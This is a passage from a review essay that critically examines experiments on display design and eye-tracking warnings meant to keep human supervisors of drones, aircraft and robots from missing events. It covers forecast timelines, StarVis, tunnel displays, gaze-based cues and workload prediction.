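There are only 20 ways to divide six people into two groups of three. Even if everyone with the plain timeline had outscored everyone with the forecast, a test based only on the ranking of the scores would give a two-sided p-value of 2/20, or 0.10. The reported value of 0.027 must therefore depend on assumptions about how the scores are distributed, and six people are too few to check those assumptions.

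The published accounts of the experiment also differ. Mitchell and colleagues compared all four displays and found only a marginal overall effect on scores (p = 0.076). For the harder session, they report only one significant difference, between the forecast display and the automatic one (p = 0.032). Cummings and Mitchell state that the forecast group scored significantly below all three other groups. In the 2007 paper, Cummings and colleagues present only two of the displays, and they chose those two because they showed a problem with intelligent aids. Four displays make six possible pairs, so a researcher who picks one pair from the results is more likely to find a difference that is due to chance.

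Waiting times lend the explanation some support. In the harder session, drones spent longer queueing behind other tasks with the forecast display than with the plain timeline, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.074). Across both sessions, drones spent less time waiting with the forecast display while the operator was dealing with them (p = 0.006). The forecast may therefore have helped operators finish with a drone once they had turned to it, but made the others wait longer.

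The plain timeline caused trouble too. Observers noticed that many people with either timeline rarely looked at the map and often flew drones straight through danger zones. Some tried to fire because the timeline showed a target was due, then found the drone circling over a different target. People with the table of times turned their heads from screen to screen, because they had to compare its entries with a clock on the map screen. A convenient display of the schedule can thus remove a reason to look elsewhere. However, this evidence comes from observers' notes, and an observer who knows which display someone is using may be influenced by what they expect to see.

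Even if the forecast did lower scores, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the highlighting from that of the recommendations, because the two always appeared together. Mitchell and colleagues thought the result might be specific to their design, which could highlight any number of conflicts at any distance. The simulation also ran about four times faster than a real mission, so operators had unusually little time to recover from a minute of inattention.

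### StarVis, a display of consequences

For the second experiment, the researchers replaced the shading with a dashed outline around each conflict, and the recommendations with a what-if display called StarVis. StarVis shows a small grey rectangle beside each drone's timeline. When the software predicts problems in the next 15 minutes, triangles grow out of the rectangle and make it look like a star. Triangles on the left stand for late arrivals and those on the right for conflicts. Triangles at the top are for high-priority targets, those at the side for medium and those at the bottom for low. A taller triangle means more targets have the problem.

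Before requesting a delay, the operator can tick a box beside the target. Yellow triangles then show the problems that would exist if the commander agreed. In the paper's example, delaying one target would remove a low-priority conflict but make the drone late for a high-priority target. With the earlier display, an operator could easily have requested this delay without realising that it would affect the high-priority target.

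The researchers built two versions. The local version showed how a delay would affect the drone in question, and the "quasi-global" version showed how it would affect all four. They looked alike until the operator ticked a box. Fifteen people took part, an average of five per display, with a third group using only the timeline and its dashed outlines. Cummings and Brzezinski give the comparisons in full:

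| Comparison | Performance score | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Local StarVis and quasi-global StarVis | Local better (p = 0.004) | Local better (p = 0.013) |
| Local StarVis and timeline alone | Local better (p = 0.009) | Local better (p = 0.004) |
| Quasi-global StarVis and timeline alone | No significant difference (p = 0.903) | No significant difference (p = 0.775) |

The researchers worked out situation awareness from events that also lowered the performance score, such as missed targets and flights into danger zones. The two columns in the table are therefore not independent, and together they support one main finding, that people managed the mission better with the local version.

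Cummings and colleagues think the quasi-global version gave operators too much to take in. One tick could change the triangles on all four stars, and the operator had to check each star and judge whether the changes were good or bad overall. Operators often selected and deselected the same target repeatedly to see what changed, an average of 18.2 times with the quasi-global version and 8.7 times with the local one. Cummings and Brzezinski later wrote that only operators with the quasi-global version did this, which does not fit those averages.

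This toggling may itself be a fixation, since people repeated an action that had not yet given them an answer. Neither account reports how long the toggling lasted or which drones needed attention in the meantime, and a researcher would need both facts to tell whether it was a fixation.

Scores were lower among people who requested more delays (r = −0.550) and higher among those who fixed more late arrivals (r = 0.553). Each correlation accounts for about 30 percent of the variation in scores. Together they suggest that the best operators dealt with misses that were certain to happen and left most conflicts alone. But the score included a penalty for excessive delay requests, which partly accounts for the first correlation, and people who were already struggling may have asked for more delays. The penalty does not explain the advantage of the local version, because its users still outscored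 those with the quasi-global version (p = 0.001) and those with the timeline alone (p = 0.039) when Cummings and Brzezinski adjusted for the number of requests.

### Did StarVis prevent fixation?

Cummings and colleagues suggest that neither version of StarVis caused the fixation on future conflicts that they had seen in the first experiment. They had to compare the two experiments to reach this view, because nobody in the second used the highlighted display. The participants also differed. Nine of the 12 in the first experiment were air force officers or officer trainees, while those in the second were students and young professionals.

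StarVis also did not clearly reduce delay requests, the behaviour that had first suggested fixation, as their number did not differ significantly among the three displays in the second experiment. Neither experiment tracked where people looked. There is good evidence that the local version helped people manage a schedule, but much less that it did so by preventing fixation.

In *Decision support visualizations for schedule management of multiple unmanned aerial vehicles* (2007), Brzezinski, Seybold and Cummings tested whether an even simpler display would work better by comparing StarVis with BarVis, a bar chart that showed late arrivals but not conflicts. People performed best and rated their workload lowest with StarVis, even though the best operators had concentrated on late arrivals. They performed less well with BarVis, but just as consistently when the pace of the mission changed. Forecasts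 of busy periods therefore seem worth showing, provided they are not the most prominent thing on the screen.

The success of the local version is hard to reconcile with the argument that separate countdowns mislead. The drones share one operator, and a display that covers only drone 3 cannot show that delaying its task will create a clash with drone 5. The explanation may be that the quasi-global StarVis left operators to combine four changing shapes themselves, whereas a latest start time is a single figure that the software works out from all the tasks. These experiments did not test a joint forecast reduced to one figure. The drones also flew independent missions, and Cummings and colleagues warn that a rule of thumb can fail in a situation it does not suit. A local display might do worse with drones that had to arrive at the same place together.

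### Flight paths drawn as tunnels

Pilots have a longer history with displays that show the path ahead. A tunnel display, also called a highway in the sky, draws the path as a series of frames that the pilot steers through. In the pooled experiments on unexpected events, pilots with such a display missed about twice as many events outside the window, which suggests that it can be dangerous. Wickens and Alexander reviewed simulator studies from two NASA research centres and the University of Illinois in 2009. They found that pilots missed unexpected events often enough to cause concern, and more often when a compelling three-dimensional display drew their attention into the cockpit. The review probably covers many of the same experiments, so it adds little independent evidence.

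An experiment in *Factors Affecting Task Management in Aviation* (Iani and Wickens, 2007) suggests the opposite. Forty pilots flew three curved approaches in a simulator. Half had a tunnel display, and the others followed the same route by reading headings and altitudes from a text panel. Both groups also saw computer-drawn terrain, with a small weather map in the corner of the display.

Four minutes into the third approach, a storm on the map changed direction. About 45 seconds later, the pilot had to choose between a short route and a longer one that avoided the weather. Half of the pilots also heard about the storm from air traffic control. For half of the pilots, the storm was severe and heading for the short route, and for the rest it was moderate and would miss that route. After the flight, the researchers asked the pilots whether they had noticed a change in the weather. Each row of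 the table represents ten pilots.

| Display | Source of weather information | Reported noticing the change | Took the short route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel | Map only | 40% | 70% |
| Tunnel | Map and radio call | 80% | 40% |
| Text panel | Map only | 0% | 80% |
| Text panel | Map and radio call | 40% | 50% |

Of the 20 pilots with the tunnel, 12 reported noticing the change, compared with 4 of the 20 without it. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 10 to 62 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Still, the tunnel clearly did not make these pilots less aware of the weather.

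The likely reason is that the tunnel made the route easier to follow, which left pilots more attention for the map. Pilots with the tunnel strayed an average of 14.8 metres from the planned path, compared with 202.6 metres for those without it.

However, the comparison was biased towards the tunnel, because flying a curved approach from a text panel is hard. The benefit might have been smaller against a better conventional display. Both groups also seem to have had a symbol that predicted the aircraft's position five seconds ahead. If so, the experiment tested the effect of drawing the planned path and provides little evidence about the value of the prediction.

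Pilots' route choices give weaker support than their memories. Of those with the tunnel, 55 percent took the short route, compared with 65 percent of the others, a difference that was not significant. Route choice is an imperfect test, because the short route was safe when the storm was moderate. When the storm was severe, the controller also told pilots to take the other approach, so some may have changed course without looking at the map. Even so, a much better awareness of the weather ought to have affected the pilots' choices more.

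Iani and Wickens also looked for signs that pilots could shift their attention away from the tunnel. When the storm was severe, the tunnel group's path error rose over the ten seconds after the storm changed direction, which suggests that these pilots had shifted their attention to the weather. But Iani and Wickens measured the rise as a percentage of the earlier error, which makes the same increase look larger when the earlier error was small. An extra 15 metres is a 100 percent rise from an error of 15 metres, but only a 7.5 percent rise from an error of 200 metres. The storm also turned too slowly for anyone to see the change as it happened, and the radio call made no difference to the error, so it is unclear what the pilots were reacting to.

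Iani and Wickens give two reasons why their result might differ from earlier ones. Checking the weather was part of the pilots' job, whereas the events in the earlier studies were complete surprises. The weather map was also inside the cockpit, while the missed events were outside. Both explanations are plausible, so the findings need not conflict. A tunnel may leave pilots more attention for nearby things they know they should check, while making them less likely to see a truck on the runway.

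Stark (2004), in *Pilot Performance and Eye Movement Activity with Varying Levels of Display Integration*, recorded the gaze of 16 commercial pilots who flew simulated approaches with and without synthetic vision, a computer-drawn view of the terrain. Synthetic vision changed where they looked only slightly, though they looked less at the altimeter and at the glideslope indicator, which shows whether the aircraft is above or below its proper descent path. Stark concluded that synthetic vision should not harm how pilots gather information. That may be right if the terrain view gives them the same information as the instruments, but counts of gaze fixations cannot show whether they would have caught an unexpected change in altitude. Synthetic vision also helped pilots hold their path when workload was low, but the benefit was less evident when workload was high, which is when a supervisor would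 need it most.

### Which properties separate help from harm?

The tunnel reduced the pilot's work by simplifying a task she was already doing, and she could tell she was doing it well enough when the aircraft was inside the frames. The highlighted timeline added to operators' work by giving them another task, clearing conflicts, which had no clear end. A forecast seems more likely to free attention when it helps with a decision the operator already has to make, and more likely to hold attention when it gives her a new problem to solve. This is an inference from quite different experiments, none of which was designed to test it.

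The best direct evidence concerns how much information the operator has to combine. Two versions of StarVis differed only in how far they traced the effects of a delay, and people did much better when they had to consider only one drone's schedule. Only about five people used each display, so the size of that advantage is uncertain.

Matching prominence to importance is a reasonable idea but less well tested. Operators with the shaded timeline pursued conflicts that mattered less than late arrivals, but the researchers never varied the shading on its own. They also never tested a version that showed how uncertain each forecast was, which might have stopped operators from worrying about conflicts 15 minutes away or might have given them more to study.

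The location of the neglected event also seems to matter, as does whether the operator expects to check there. A display that makes drone 3 easier to monitor may give her time to check drone 5 if she expects to do so and its panel is next to the forecast. But the same display may keep her from noticing an unexpected failure of drone 5 that appears on another screen.

For the coastal survey, these findings would support a timeline that makes drone 5's current request stand out more than a possible clash in 12 minutes, and that lets the operator test a change to one drone at a time. But even a well-designed timeline cannot help her if she is too absorbed in drone 3's motor readings to look at it.

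## Can a system predict that an operator will miss something, and warn in time?

Software with an eye tracker can detect that an operator has not looked at a drone, and calculate from the drone's route when that will matter. It can then estimate the chance that she will respond too late, and draw her attention to the drone while she still has time to act. Gartenberg, Trafton and colleagues tested such a system on people supervising simulated drones (*Dynamic Operator Overload*, 2014). Its warnings halved the damage to the drones compared with no warnings.

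### How the model predicts a miss

The dynamic operator overload model adapts fan-out, the estimate of how many vehicles one person can supervise. Fan-out is a single number for a whole system, whereas this model produces a probability that changes from moment to moment. *Adaptive Automation and Cue Invocation* (Gartenberg, Breslow and colleagues, 2013) describes the model and reports two experiments with it.

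Each participant supervised five drones that flew in straight lines towards targets on a map. The map also had 18 circular hazards, and every four seconds one jumped to a new position, sometimes into a drone's path. A drone that flew through a hazard took damage. To prevent this, the participant could give the drone another target or add waypoints that led it round the hazard. When a drone reached its target, the participant had to find an object, such as a ship or a car, in a photograph. The other drones kept flying during the search, but the participant could not command them until it was over.

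Every 500 milliseconds, the model calculates the chance that a drone heading for a hazard will take damage. It uses three measurements:

- the time available, from the moment the drone's path first crosses the hazard to the moment the drone would reach it
- the time the operator takes to look at the objects involved, such as the drone and the hazard
- the number of gaze fixations she makes on other objects

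Each measurement stands in for a term in the fan-out formula. The time available is a kind of neglect time. The delay before the operator looks at the hazard represents waiting caused by not noticing the problem, and gaze fixations elsewhere represent other tasks queued ahead of it. When the predicted probability of a miss passes a set threshold, the hazard, normally yellow, flashes blue.

Suppose drone 5's path crosses a storm 40 seconds ahead. If the operator looks at drone 5 straight away, the estimated risk should stay low and nothing flashes. If she makes 30 gaze fixations on drone 3's panel and none on drone 5, the risk should climb until the storm flashes on her map.

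The cue shows the operator where to look, but she still decides what to do. The software could have rerouted the drone itself, but Gartenberg and colleagues cite evidence that more automation can reduce situation awareness and make people complacent.

In the 2014 paper, Gartenberg and colleagues also report that the model worked well on variants of the original task. The halving of damage is a large effect, but the comparison was with people who had no cues, which is a weak test. Any flashing hazard might have helped, whether or not the software tracked where the operator was looking. The two 2013 experiments were a harder test because they compared the model's cues with other cues.

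### A flash on the right hazard or on a random one

In the first experiment, the model decided when a hazard would flash for every participant. For half of them, the hazard that threatened a drone flashed. For the others, the software picked one of the 18 hazards at random, so it was almost always the wrong one. Each participant did two ten-minute sessions.

Each group had about 11 people. Those with correctly placed cues averaged 1.86 damage events, compared with 3.95 for those with random cues (p < 0.05). People with correct cues looked at the flashing hazard 61 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for the random-cue group. Once they had looked at the threatened drone or the objects around it, they dealt with the threat 97 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for the random-cue group.

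The comparison shows that the cue has to point to the right place, but not how much a correct cue helps, because the experiment had no group without cues. Random flashes may have made people perform worse by directing them to harmless hazards or by leading them to ignore flashes altogether. Some of the gap between 1.86 and 3.95 could therefore be harm from random cues rather than a benefit of correct ones.

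### An early cue or a late one

In the second experiment, Gartenberg and colleagues compared the model with a much simpler rule that flashes the hazard as soon as a drone's path crosses it, wherever the operator is looking. This rule needs no eye tracker or model of the operator. The researchers analysed data from 45 students.

| | Simple rule | Overload model |
|---|---|---|
| Average time from cue to possible damage | 40.9 s | 26.8 s |
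| Damage events | 2.70 | 3.77 |
| Looked at the threatened drone or nearby objects after the cue | 90% | 85% |
| Dealt with the threat after looking | 94% | 94% |
| Time from looking at the cue to acting | 7.3 s | 5.5 s |
| Times people looked, then dealt with another problem first | 12.2 | 5.3 |

People with the simple rule had fewer damage events on average than people with the model, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.31). The published margins of error imply a 95 percent confidence interval from about one fewer damage event with the model to about three more, so the experiment does not rule out a modest advantage for either.

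Damage also varied widely between samples. The model's users averaged 3.77 damage events in this experiment and 1.86 in the first, although the task, cue and instructions were the same. The higher average was close to the average for people who saw random cues in the first experiment. Comparing groups across the two experiments would therefore be a mistake, as would treating either figure as the model's typical performance.

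The two kinds of cue seemed to produce different mistakes. Gartenberg and colleagues sorted the failures into three types. In a noticing error, the participant never looked at the threatened drone or the objects around it. In a time-out error, they looked too late to act. In a delay error, they looked in time but chose to do something else and did not come back soon enough.

Delay errors made up a larger share of failures with the simple rule (p < 0.05). An operator who sees a flash 41 seconds before the damage can reasonably decide to finish what she is doing first, but she must then remember to return. Noticing errors tended to make up a larger share with the model's later cue, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Time-out errors were about equally common with both.

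These shares are less reliable than the p-values suggest. The analysis left out people who made no errors, which reduced the sample to 35, and most of those 35 made only a few. Someone who made a single error scores 100 percent for one type and zero for the other two. The 12.2 and 5.3 in the table are counts rather than rates, and the simple rule probably produced more cues, so people would have had more chances to postpone one.

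Waiting to respond was not always a mistake, because the hazards kept moving. If the software moved one of the 18 hazards at random every four seconds, a given hazard had about a 44 percent chance of jumping somewhere else within 41 seconds, and about a 30 percent chance within 27. An operator who waited would often find that the problem had gone. A real storm or restricted area seldom disappears so quickly, so delay might do more harm outside this simulation.

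Gartenberg and colleagues suggest giving the operator two cues, an early one so that she notices the problem and another at the critical moment in case she has forgotten it. The second cue would need to appear only if she had not yet acted, which the software can determine from the drone's route. No participant in these experiments used such a system. Gartenberg and colleagues also expect trained operators to make fewer delay errors than students, because they would better understand how much time they have.

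### Is it worth tracking the operator?

The overload model warns late partly because its evidence builds up only while the operator keeps looking elsewhere. When drone 5's path first crosses a storm, the software has no evidence that she will miss it. By the time it does, she has lost some of the time she could have used to respond. A more sensitive threshold would trigger the warning earlier, but it would also produce more unnecessary warnings.

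The delay usually left enough time to respond in this simulation. People in the first experiment took about 3.8 seconds to respond to a correct cue, and users of the model in the second took another 5.5 seconds to act after looking. Someone who was free to respond would therefore need less than ten of the 27 seconds. But 27 seconds is an average, and some warnings must have come much later. Participants who were searching a photograph also had to finish before rerouting the drone.

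The second experiment cannot show whether the gaze data were useful, because the model's cues came later than the other cues and also depended on where the operator had looked. A third group could have separated these two effects. In that group, the hazard would have flashed 27 seconds before possible damage if the drone was still heading for it, regardless of where the operator had looked. If that group had done as well as the model's users, the cues would not have needed gaze data.

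Gaze tracking could still be valuable by reducing the number of cues. The simple rule flashes a cue for every threat, whereas the model omits the cue when it predicts that the operator will deal with the threat. The extra flashes may do little harm with five drones, but with 50, some hazard might be flashing nearly all the time, and an operator who could not tell which hazards were urgent would be no better off than without cues. Participants had also been told to complete as many photograph searches as possible, and fewer interruptions might have helped them do so. Gartenberg and colleagues report the damage but not the number of searches, so their results would not show such a benefit.

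Any such benefit must be weighed against the drawbacks of the eye tracker, which include its failure to track some people. The researchers had to discard data from 14 of the 81 people who took part in the two experiments because the tracker recorded nothing or gave poor data. A laboratory can exclude such people, but a drone company would need a way to support them, perhaps by falling back on the simple rule.

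### Predicting a skipped final step

Prediction is easier when the software can determine exactly what the person should do next. Ratwani and Trafton (2011), in *A Real-Time Eye Tracking System for Predicting and Preventing Postcompletion Errors*, studied people who forget the last step of a task because they have already achieved its main goal. Leaving the original in a photocopier is a familiar example. In a more serious case in January 2005, a crew finished work on a railway line and forgot to return a switch to its normal position. A freight train carrying chlorine took the wrong track and hit a standing train, and nine people died.

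In one of their tasks, students filled orders for ships on a computer. After a message confirmed that an order had gone through, they still had to click a button marked "complete contract". From time to time a set of addition problems covered the screen for 15 seconds, which made the students more likely to lose their place.

The prediction depends mainly on whether the person has looked at the final button and how many gaze fixations they have made since the previous step. Someone who has not looked at the button has probably forgotten it, and the intention to press it fades further with every gaze fixation elsewhere. The model combines these measurements through logistic regression, a statistical method that turns them into the odds of an error. In the published equation, a look at the button lowers the logarithm of the odds by 5.7, which divides the odds by about 300. Each gaze fixation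 raises the logarithm by 0.63, which multiplies the odds by about 1.9, so about nine gaze fixations offset one look at the button.

Ratwani and Trafton tried different thresholds on data from 30 students and chose a 75 percent chance of error as the threshold. With the published weights, the software would reach this threshold at the second gaze fixation if the person had not looked at the button, and only at the eleventh if they had. The model caught 15 of 18 errors in the ship task and wrongly flagged 11 of 208 correct actions. When 36 other students did a share-trading task, the same equation and threshold caught 25 of 27 errors and wrongly flagged 37 of 365 correct actions.

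Errors are rare, so even these low false-alarm rates produce many unnecessary warnings. In the ship task, 15 of 26 warnings would have been correct, and in the share task only 25 of 62.

In a third experiment, the software ran the calculation while people worked, and a large red arrow pointed to the button whenever the risk reached 75 percent. Fifteen people had this system and 15 did not. Those without it skipped the final step in 17 of 180 orders (9.4 percent), while those with it skipped the step in 3 of 180 (1.7 percent). The arrow appeared on 25 of the 180 orders. If the people with the system would otherwise have made about 17 errors too, perhaps ten of the arrows were unnecessary.

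This is better evidence for the value of prediction than the drone experiments, because the software showed the arrow on only one order in seven and still prevented most errors. But Ratwani and Trafton did not compare it with an arrow that appeared every time. They argue that people find a constant cue annoying and learn to ignore it. That may well be true over months of work, but a constant arrow might have done just as well in a short experiment. The drone experiments did include a comparison of this kind, and the simple rule matched the overload model.

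The success is also hard to repeat with a supervisor. The computer could identify the correct next button, but often nobody can specify the right next action for someone supervising five drones, one of which has a failing motor. The warning came half a second to two seconds before the expected error, which is enough time to stop someone clicking the wrong button but not to reroute a drone. Ratwani and Trafton doubt that their equation would work for other procedural errors, such as repeating a step, because those have different causes. The errors were also lapses of memory, and the people who made them were not necessarily absorbed in anything else.

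The method would suit the routine parts of a supervisor's work. Ratwani and Trafton propose using it in aircraft flight computers, among other uses, because pilots sometimes edit a route and forget to press the button that activates it. A drone operator would make the same mistake by redrawing drone 3's route and turning to drone 5 without sending the new route.

### Cues that react to an unseen change

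Some systems wait until something has happened, then check whether the operator looks at it. Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026), in *Eyes on the Mission*, tested one in a simulated military command centre. Each participant commanded a mission to protect a convoy travelling through hostile territory, while three simulated operators flew drones ahead to look for missiles. The information was spread over three 70-inch screens and a tabletop display.

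An eye tracker in front of the central map followed the commander's gaze. If a drone was destroyed or the convoy entered a threatened area, and the commander did not look at the relevant part of the display within three seconds, the software added a message, a change of colour or a blinking red box. If the commander was already looking there, the software added nothing.

This system detects a lapse that has already lasted three seconds, rather than predicting one. It doesn't need to estimate what the commander will do, so it is simpler than the overload model and less likely to be wrong about the commander. But it cannot prevent the event that triggers it, whereas the overload model tries to draw attention to a hazard before the drone reaches it. When a commander learns that a drone has been destroyed, they can send another to cover the area, but it is too late to save the first.

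Twenty-five students, most of them in military training, each completed one mission with the cues and one without, in an order that varied between people. Twice in each mission, the researchers took the commander away to work on another problem, then brought them back to face a decision. Half the score depended on the convoy's remaining health, 35 percent on how fast the mission finished and 15 percent on reporting late air strikes.

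Scores were higher overall with the cues (p = 0.013), but the gain appeared only among people whose first mission had no cues (p < 0.001). Those who had the cues first scored about the same in both missions (p = 0.77). Jei and colleagues suggest that the cues may be most useful to people who already know the task.

A simpler explanation is that people usually improve with practice, so the second mission should go better than the first. Suppose practice and cues each add ten points. Someone who gets the cues second gains 20 points between missions, and someone who gets them first gains nothing, because losing the cues cancels the gain from practice. The results show this pattern, which can occur even if the cues don't help experienced people more. If the cues did help experienced people more, those who got them second should have had a higher average over the two missions. Their average did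 not differ significantly from that of the others (p = 0.54), although a sample of 25 people provides only a weak test.

On this reading the cues helped both groups, but it is not clear how. They did not significantly shorten the time people took to make their first decision after an interruption. People spent less time looking at the convoy's health when they had the cues, a median of 13 seconds compared with 19 (p = 0.046). They might have been using their attention better, or there may just have been less to look at because the convoy was losing health less often. This was also one of 16 comparisons of gaze, so one result of this size could easily be due to chance.

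The most puzzling finding is that 88 percent of participants reported not noticing the cues, even though a red box that blinks to attract attention is meant to be noticed. Jei and colleagues present this as a sign that the cues were unobtrusive, and suggest that people may have used the information unconsciously. Participants may instead have seen the messages and taken them for a normal part of the display, since nobody had told them which mission included the cues. One participant described checking the map for the lost drone after a message appeared, which is a conscious response. The published results do not include how often the cues appeared or whether people then looked at them, so it is hard to credit the cues with the whole improvement.

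Jei, Armstrong and Sasangohar (2026), in *Attention Dynamics and Adaptive Decision Support in C5ISR*, followed this up with 35 participants, all of whom had the cues. In one mission the cues were only visual, and in the other they came with a beep and a spoken message. Sound was associated with a score 8.8 points higher out of 100, but the result was barely significant (p = 0.049). It is also less trustworthy because, in the main analysis, the researchers treated the 70 missions as independent, although each person had contributed two, and chose variables from a long list according to how well they fitted.

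The follow-up also measured how people's gaze moved among 21 areas of the map. Those who repeated long sequences of looks tended to score lower, and those whose repeated sequences varied more in length tended to score higher. These correlations were calculated afterwards across whole missions, so they do not show that a commander's gaze becomes rigid shortly before they miss something. If it does, a future system might treat a rigid pattern of looking as an early sign of trouble.

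### Forecasting workload

Another approach is to forecast when an operator will have too much to do, without predicting which event they will miss. A dispatcher could then hand some drones over to a colleague before that happens. Researchers usually measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate six things, such as mental demand, effort and frustration, after finishing a task.

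In *Predictive Model for Workload in Remote Operators During sUAS Contingency Scenarios*, Chandarana, Shyr and Tyson (2023) tried to estimate these ratings from what operators did. Ten pilots each supervised 12 simulated delivery drones in four trials of about 15 minutes. Twice in each trial, part of the airspace closed and the pilot had to reroute two or four drones. Because of the pandemic, pilots watched over a video link and told a researcher which commands to enter.

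The model classified each rating as high or low, split at the median, so guessing would be right about half the time. It was right 76 percent of the time for effort, 75 percent for mental demand, 66 percent for time pressure and 64 percent for frustration. The time a pilot took to send the first new route helped predict all four ratings. A slow first response may be a sign of high workload that software could detect without an eye tracker.

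The model would probably be less accurate than this on new pilots. Chandarana and colleagues tried every combination of seven measurements with nine ways of dividing the data, which makes 1,143 versions for each rating, and reported the best. They also divided the data at random, so the model could be tested on pilots whose data it had already learned from. The model used measurements from a trial to classify ratings that pilots gave at the end of that trial, so it did not make a forecast, despite the paper's title. The researchers leave real-time use to future work, in which they aim to suggest when an operator should hand some vehicles to someone else.

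Stevens and colleagues come closer to a real forecast with a model that projects how well each member of a team will perform. They based it on ACT-R, a computer simulation of human memory, perception and action, and compared its output with the behaviour of eight people who did an easy and a difficult version of a surveillance task for 30 minutes each. Eight people are enough to check that such a model is roughly realistic, but not to show that reassigning tasks based on its projections would prevent errors.

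A workload forecast would also miss some lapses. In Kennedy's landing experiment, the people with full automation rated their workload lowest and missed the truck on the runway most often. A system that warned only of overload would not have warned them. It might also miss an operator who is absorbed in drone 3 and does not feel busy because she has stopped thinking about the other four.

AI agents can predict the workload of a task before a person attempts it. In *Synthetic TLX*, Kuo, Morris and colleagues (2026) had 162 people write emails, shop on a website or solve a mystery with a chatbot, and then rate the workload. An agent based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model predicted those ratings. It predicted best when the researchers told it to imagine being a person and had it do the task first. Its average ratings then correlated with people's at up to 0.834.

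Part of that correlation may come from easy distinctions, such as rating the physical effort of writing an email as low, because the researchers pooled all six ratings. The agent rated the harder versions of a task as more demanding, but was less good at ranking them against each other. People found a website with hidden item names and badly placed information more demanding than one with extra steps and constraints, but the agent rated them the other way round. For emails, the agent also reversed people's ranking of the two harder versions, though the difference between people's ratings was only marginally significant.

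A designer would need this ranking to choose between two displays for drone operators, but Kuo and colleagues tested only everyday computer tasks. Their method predicts the average rating for a whole task. It might help a company discard a poor display before testing it on people, but it cannot predict that a particular operator will be overloaded in two minutes.

Averages can mislead even when they are accurate. *Reverse to Advance* is a paper on robot learning in which a person occasionally takes over from a robot by remote control. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) includes an estimate of how busy one person would be with N robots:

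ρ = N × (intervention time / running time)

A robot needed 42 seconds of help in 1,365 seconds of work on the most demanding of four tasks, handling a test tube. Ten such robots would keep a person busy 31 percent of the time, far below the 70 percent at which other studies found that performance deteriorated. But as the paper points out, the average doesn't limit how many robots need help at once or how long they wait.

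If each robot needs help about 3 percent of the time, independently of the others, two or more will need it at once for about 3.6 percent of the time, or roughly two minutes in every hour. Staying too long with one robot does the most harm during those minutes. Problems also tend to occur together. A gust that slows drone 3 will probably reach drones 4 and 5 as well, so an operator whose average workload is comfortable can still face several urgent tasks at once.

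## What helps when the operator does not notice the warning?

Most warnings add something to the screen, and the operator must then turn her attention to it. In the drone experiments, people sometimes failed to look even when a hazard flashed. Dehais, Causse and Tremblay (2011), in *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, explain such failures with the theory that people move their attention by disengaging from one thing, shifting to another and engaging with it. A flashing symbol shows the operator where to look, but it may not help her disengage from what she is already looking at. Dehais and colleagues therefore tried briefly removing what the operator was looking at.

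### A robot that drives home

Twenty-three French defence staff each worked with a real robot from a closed room, where they could see it only through its camera. Regis and colleagues seem to have analysed eye movements from this experiment for signs of tunneling.

The mission lasted about four minutes. The robot drove itself to a search area and scanned for a target, then prompted the participant to take over with a joystick. The participant had to bring the camera within 1.5 metres of the target and read a short message on each side. During this task the experimenter triggered a low-battery event, and the robot started back to base by itself. Moving the joystick overrode the return until the participant let go.

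The battery icon on the screen turned orange and a "Low battery" message appeared below it, the word "Supervised" flashed twice, and the mission panel switched from "Search target" to "Back to base". Participants had practised this failure once and knew they should let the robot go.

Of the twelve people who had only these three alerts, eight kept trying to identify the target. The robot's behaviour surprised them, but they reported noticing none of the alerts. The other four noticed the failure quickly and let the robot return.

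For the other 11 people, the software also removed the video when the battery failed. The space stayed blank for one second, then showed an explanation of the robot's behaviour for three. The video then came back with the explanation laid over it for another three seconds. The robot stood still throughout. All 11 noticed the failure, and ten let the robot go. The eleventh understood what had happened but believed enough charge remained, and kept working on the target for another 50 seconds, until the experiment ended.

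The groups were small, but the difference is too large to put down to luck. If the aid had made no difference, all eight misses would have fallen in the group without it only about once in a thousand times. The measurements during the battery failure also differed sharply:

| During the battery failure | Alerts only | Alerts and video removal |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent looking at the video | 91% | 60% |
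| Areas of interest scanned, out of nine | 4.7 | 7.8 |
| Change in gaze switching rate since the previous stage | −32% | +328% |
| Heart rate compared with resting | +11.5 beats per minute | +1.6 beats per minute |

### What made the difference?

The aid combined three changes, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. Removing the video may have freed people's attention. The explanation also appeared where they were looking, so they might have noticed it even with the video on. Stopping the robot gave them time to read and ended the struggle over the joystick. A group that saw the explanation over an uninterrupted video would have shown whether removing the video was necessary.

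The best evidence for removal comes from the first second, before the explanation appeared. In that second, nine of the 11 people looked at another part of the screen. Five looked at the battery gauge, three at the mission panel and one at the map, all of which could help explain what the robot was doing. But the robot had also just stopped, which might have prompted some of them to look for a reason.

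The gaze and heart-rate results add less than they seem to. Some of the fall from 91 to 60 percent occurred because the video was missing for four seconds, though this would explain only a small part of it if the stage lasted about 50 seconds. More importantly, people who have let the robot go no longer have a target to examine and no longer struggle to control it. They may therefore look around more and have a calmer heart rate because they have noticed the failure, and we cannot tell from these results which part of the aid made them notice it.

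The software removed the video at the same moment the alerts appeared, so Dehais and colleagues tested whether this could prevent operators from missing the alerts. They did not test whether it could help someone who had already missed them, which is the help an operator already absorbed in drone 3 would need.

*Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions* (Dehais, Causse and colleagues, 2012) describes the same task without the aid. Nine of the 13 participants persisted, and none of those nine glanced at the battery gauge during the failure, while each of the other four did so at least once. The participants' ages and numbers suggest that most of them were the same people as in the 2011 group without the aid, so this is probably not an independent replication. Still, the result shows that the people who persisted failed to look at the gauge, rather than looking at it without taking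 it in.

### Why removal is a last resort

An operator may need the display she is fixated on. If drone 3 is landing at two metres per second, it descends eight metres during four seconds without video. The robot could stand still while its operator read the explanation, but a fixed-wing drone has to keep flying.

Dehais and colleagues would therefore hide information only after ordinary alerts have failed, and only for serious hazards such as an imminent collision, a loss of control or landing gear in the wrong position. They also want software to analyse the situation reliably before it hides anything. They see less danger in clearing a head-up display, because the pilot can find the same information elsewhere.

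Removal also cannot help when the operator has noticed the problem but disagrees about what to do. Besides the participant who trusted the remaining charge, Dehais and colleagues mention an earlier flight-simulator experiment with a similar aid, in which two of 13 pilots continued a landing they knew to be dangerous.

### Gentler versions for air traffic controllers

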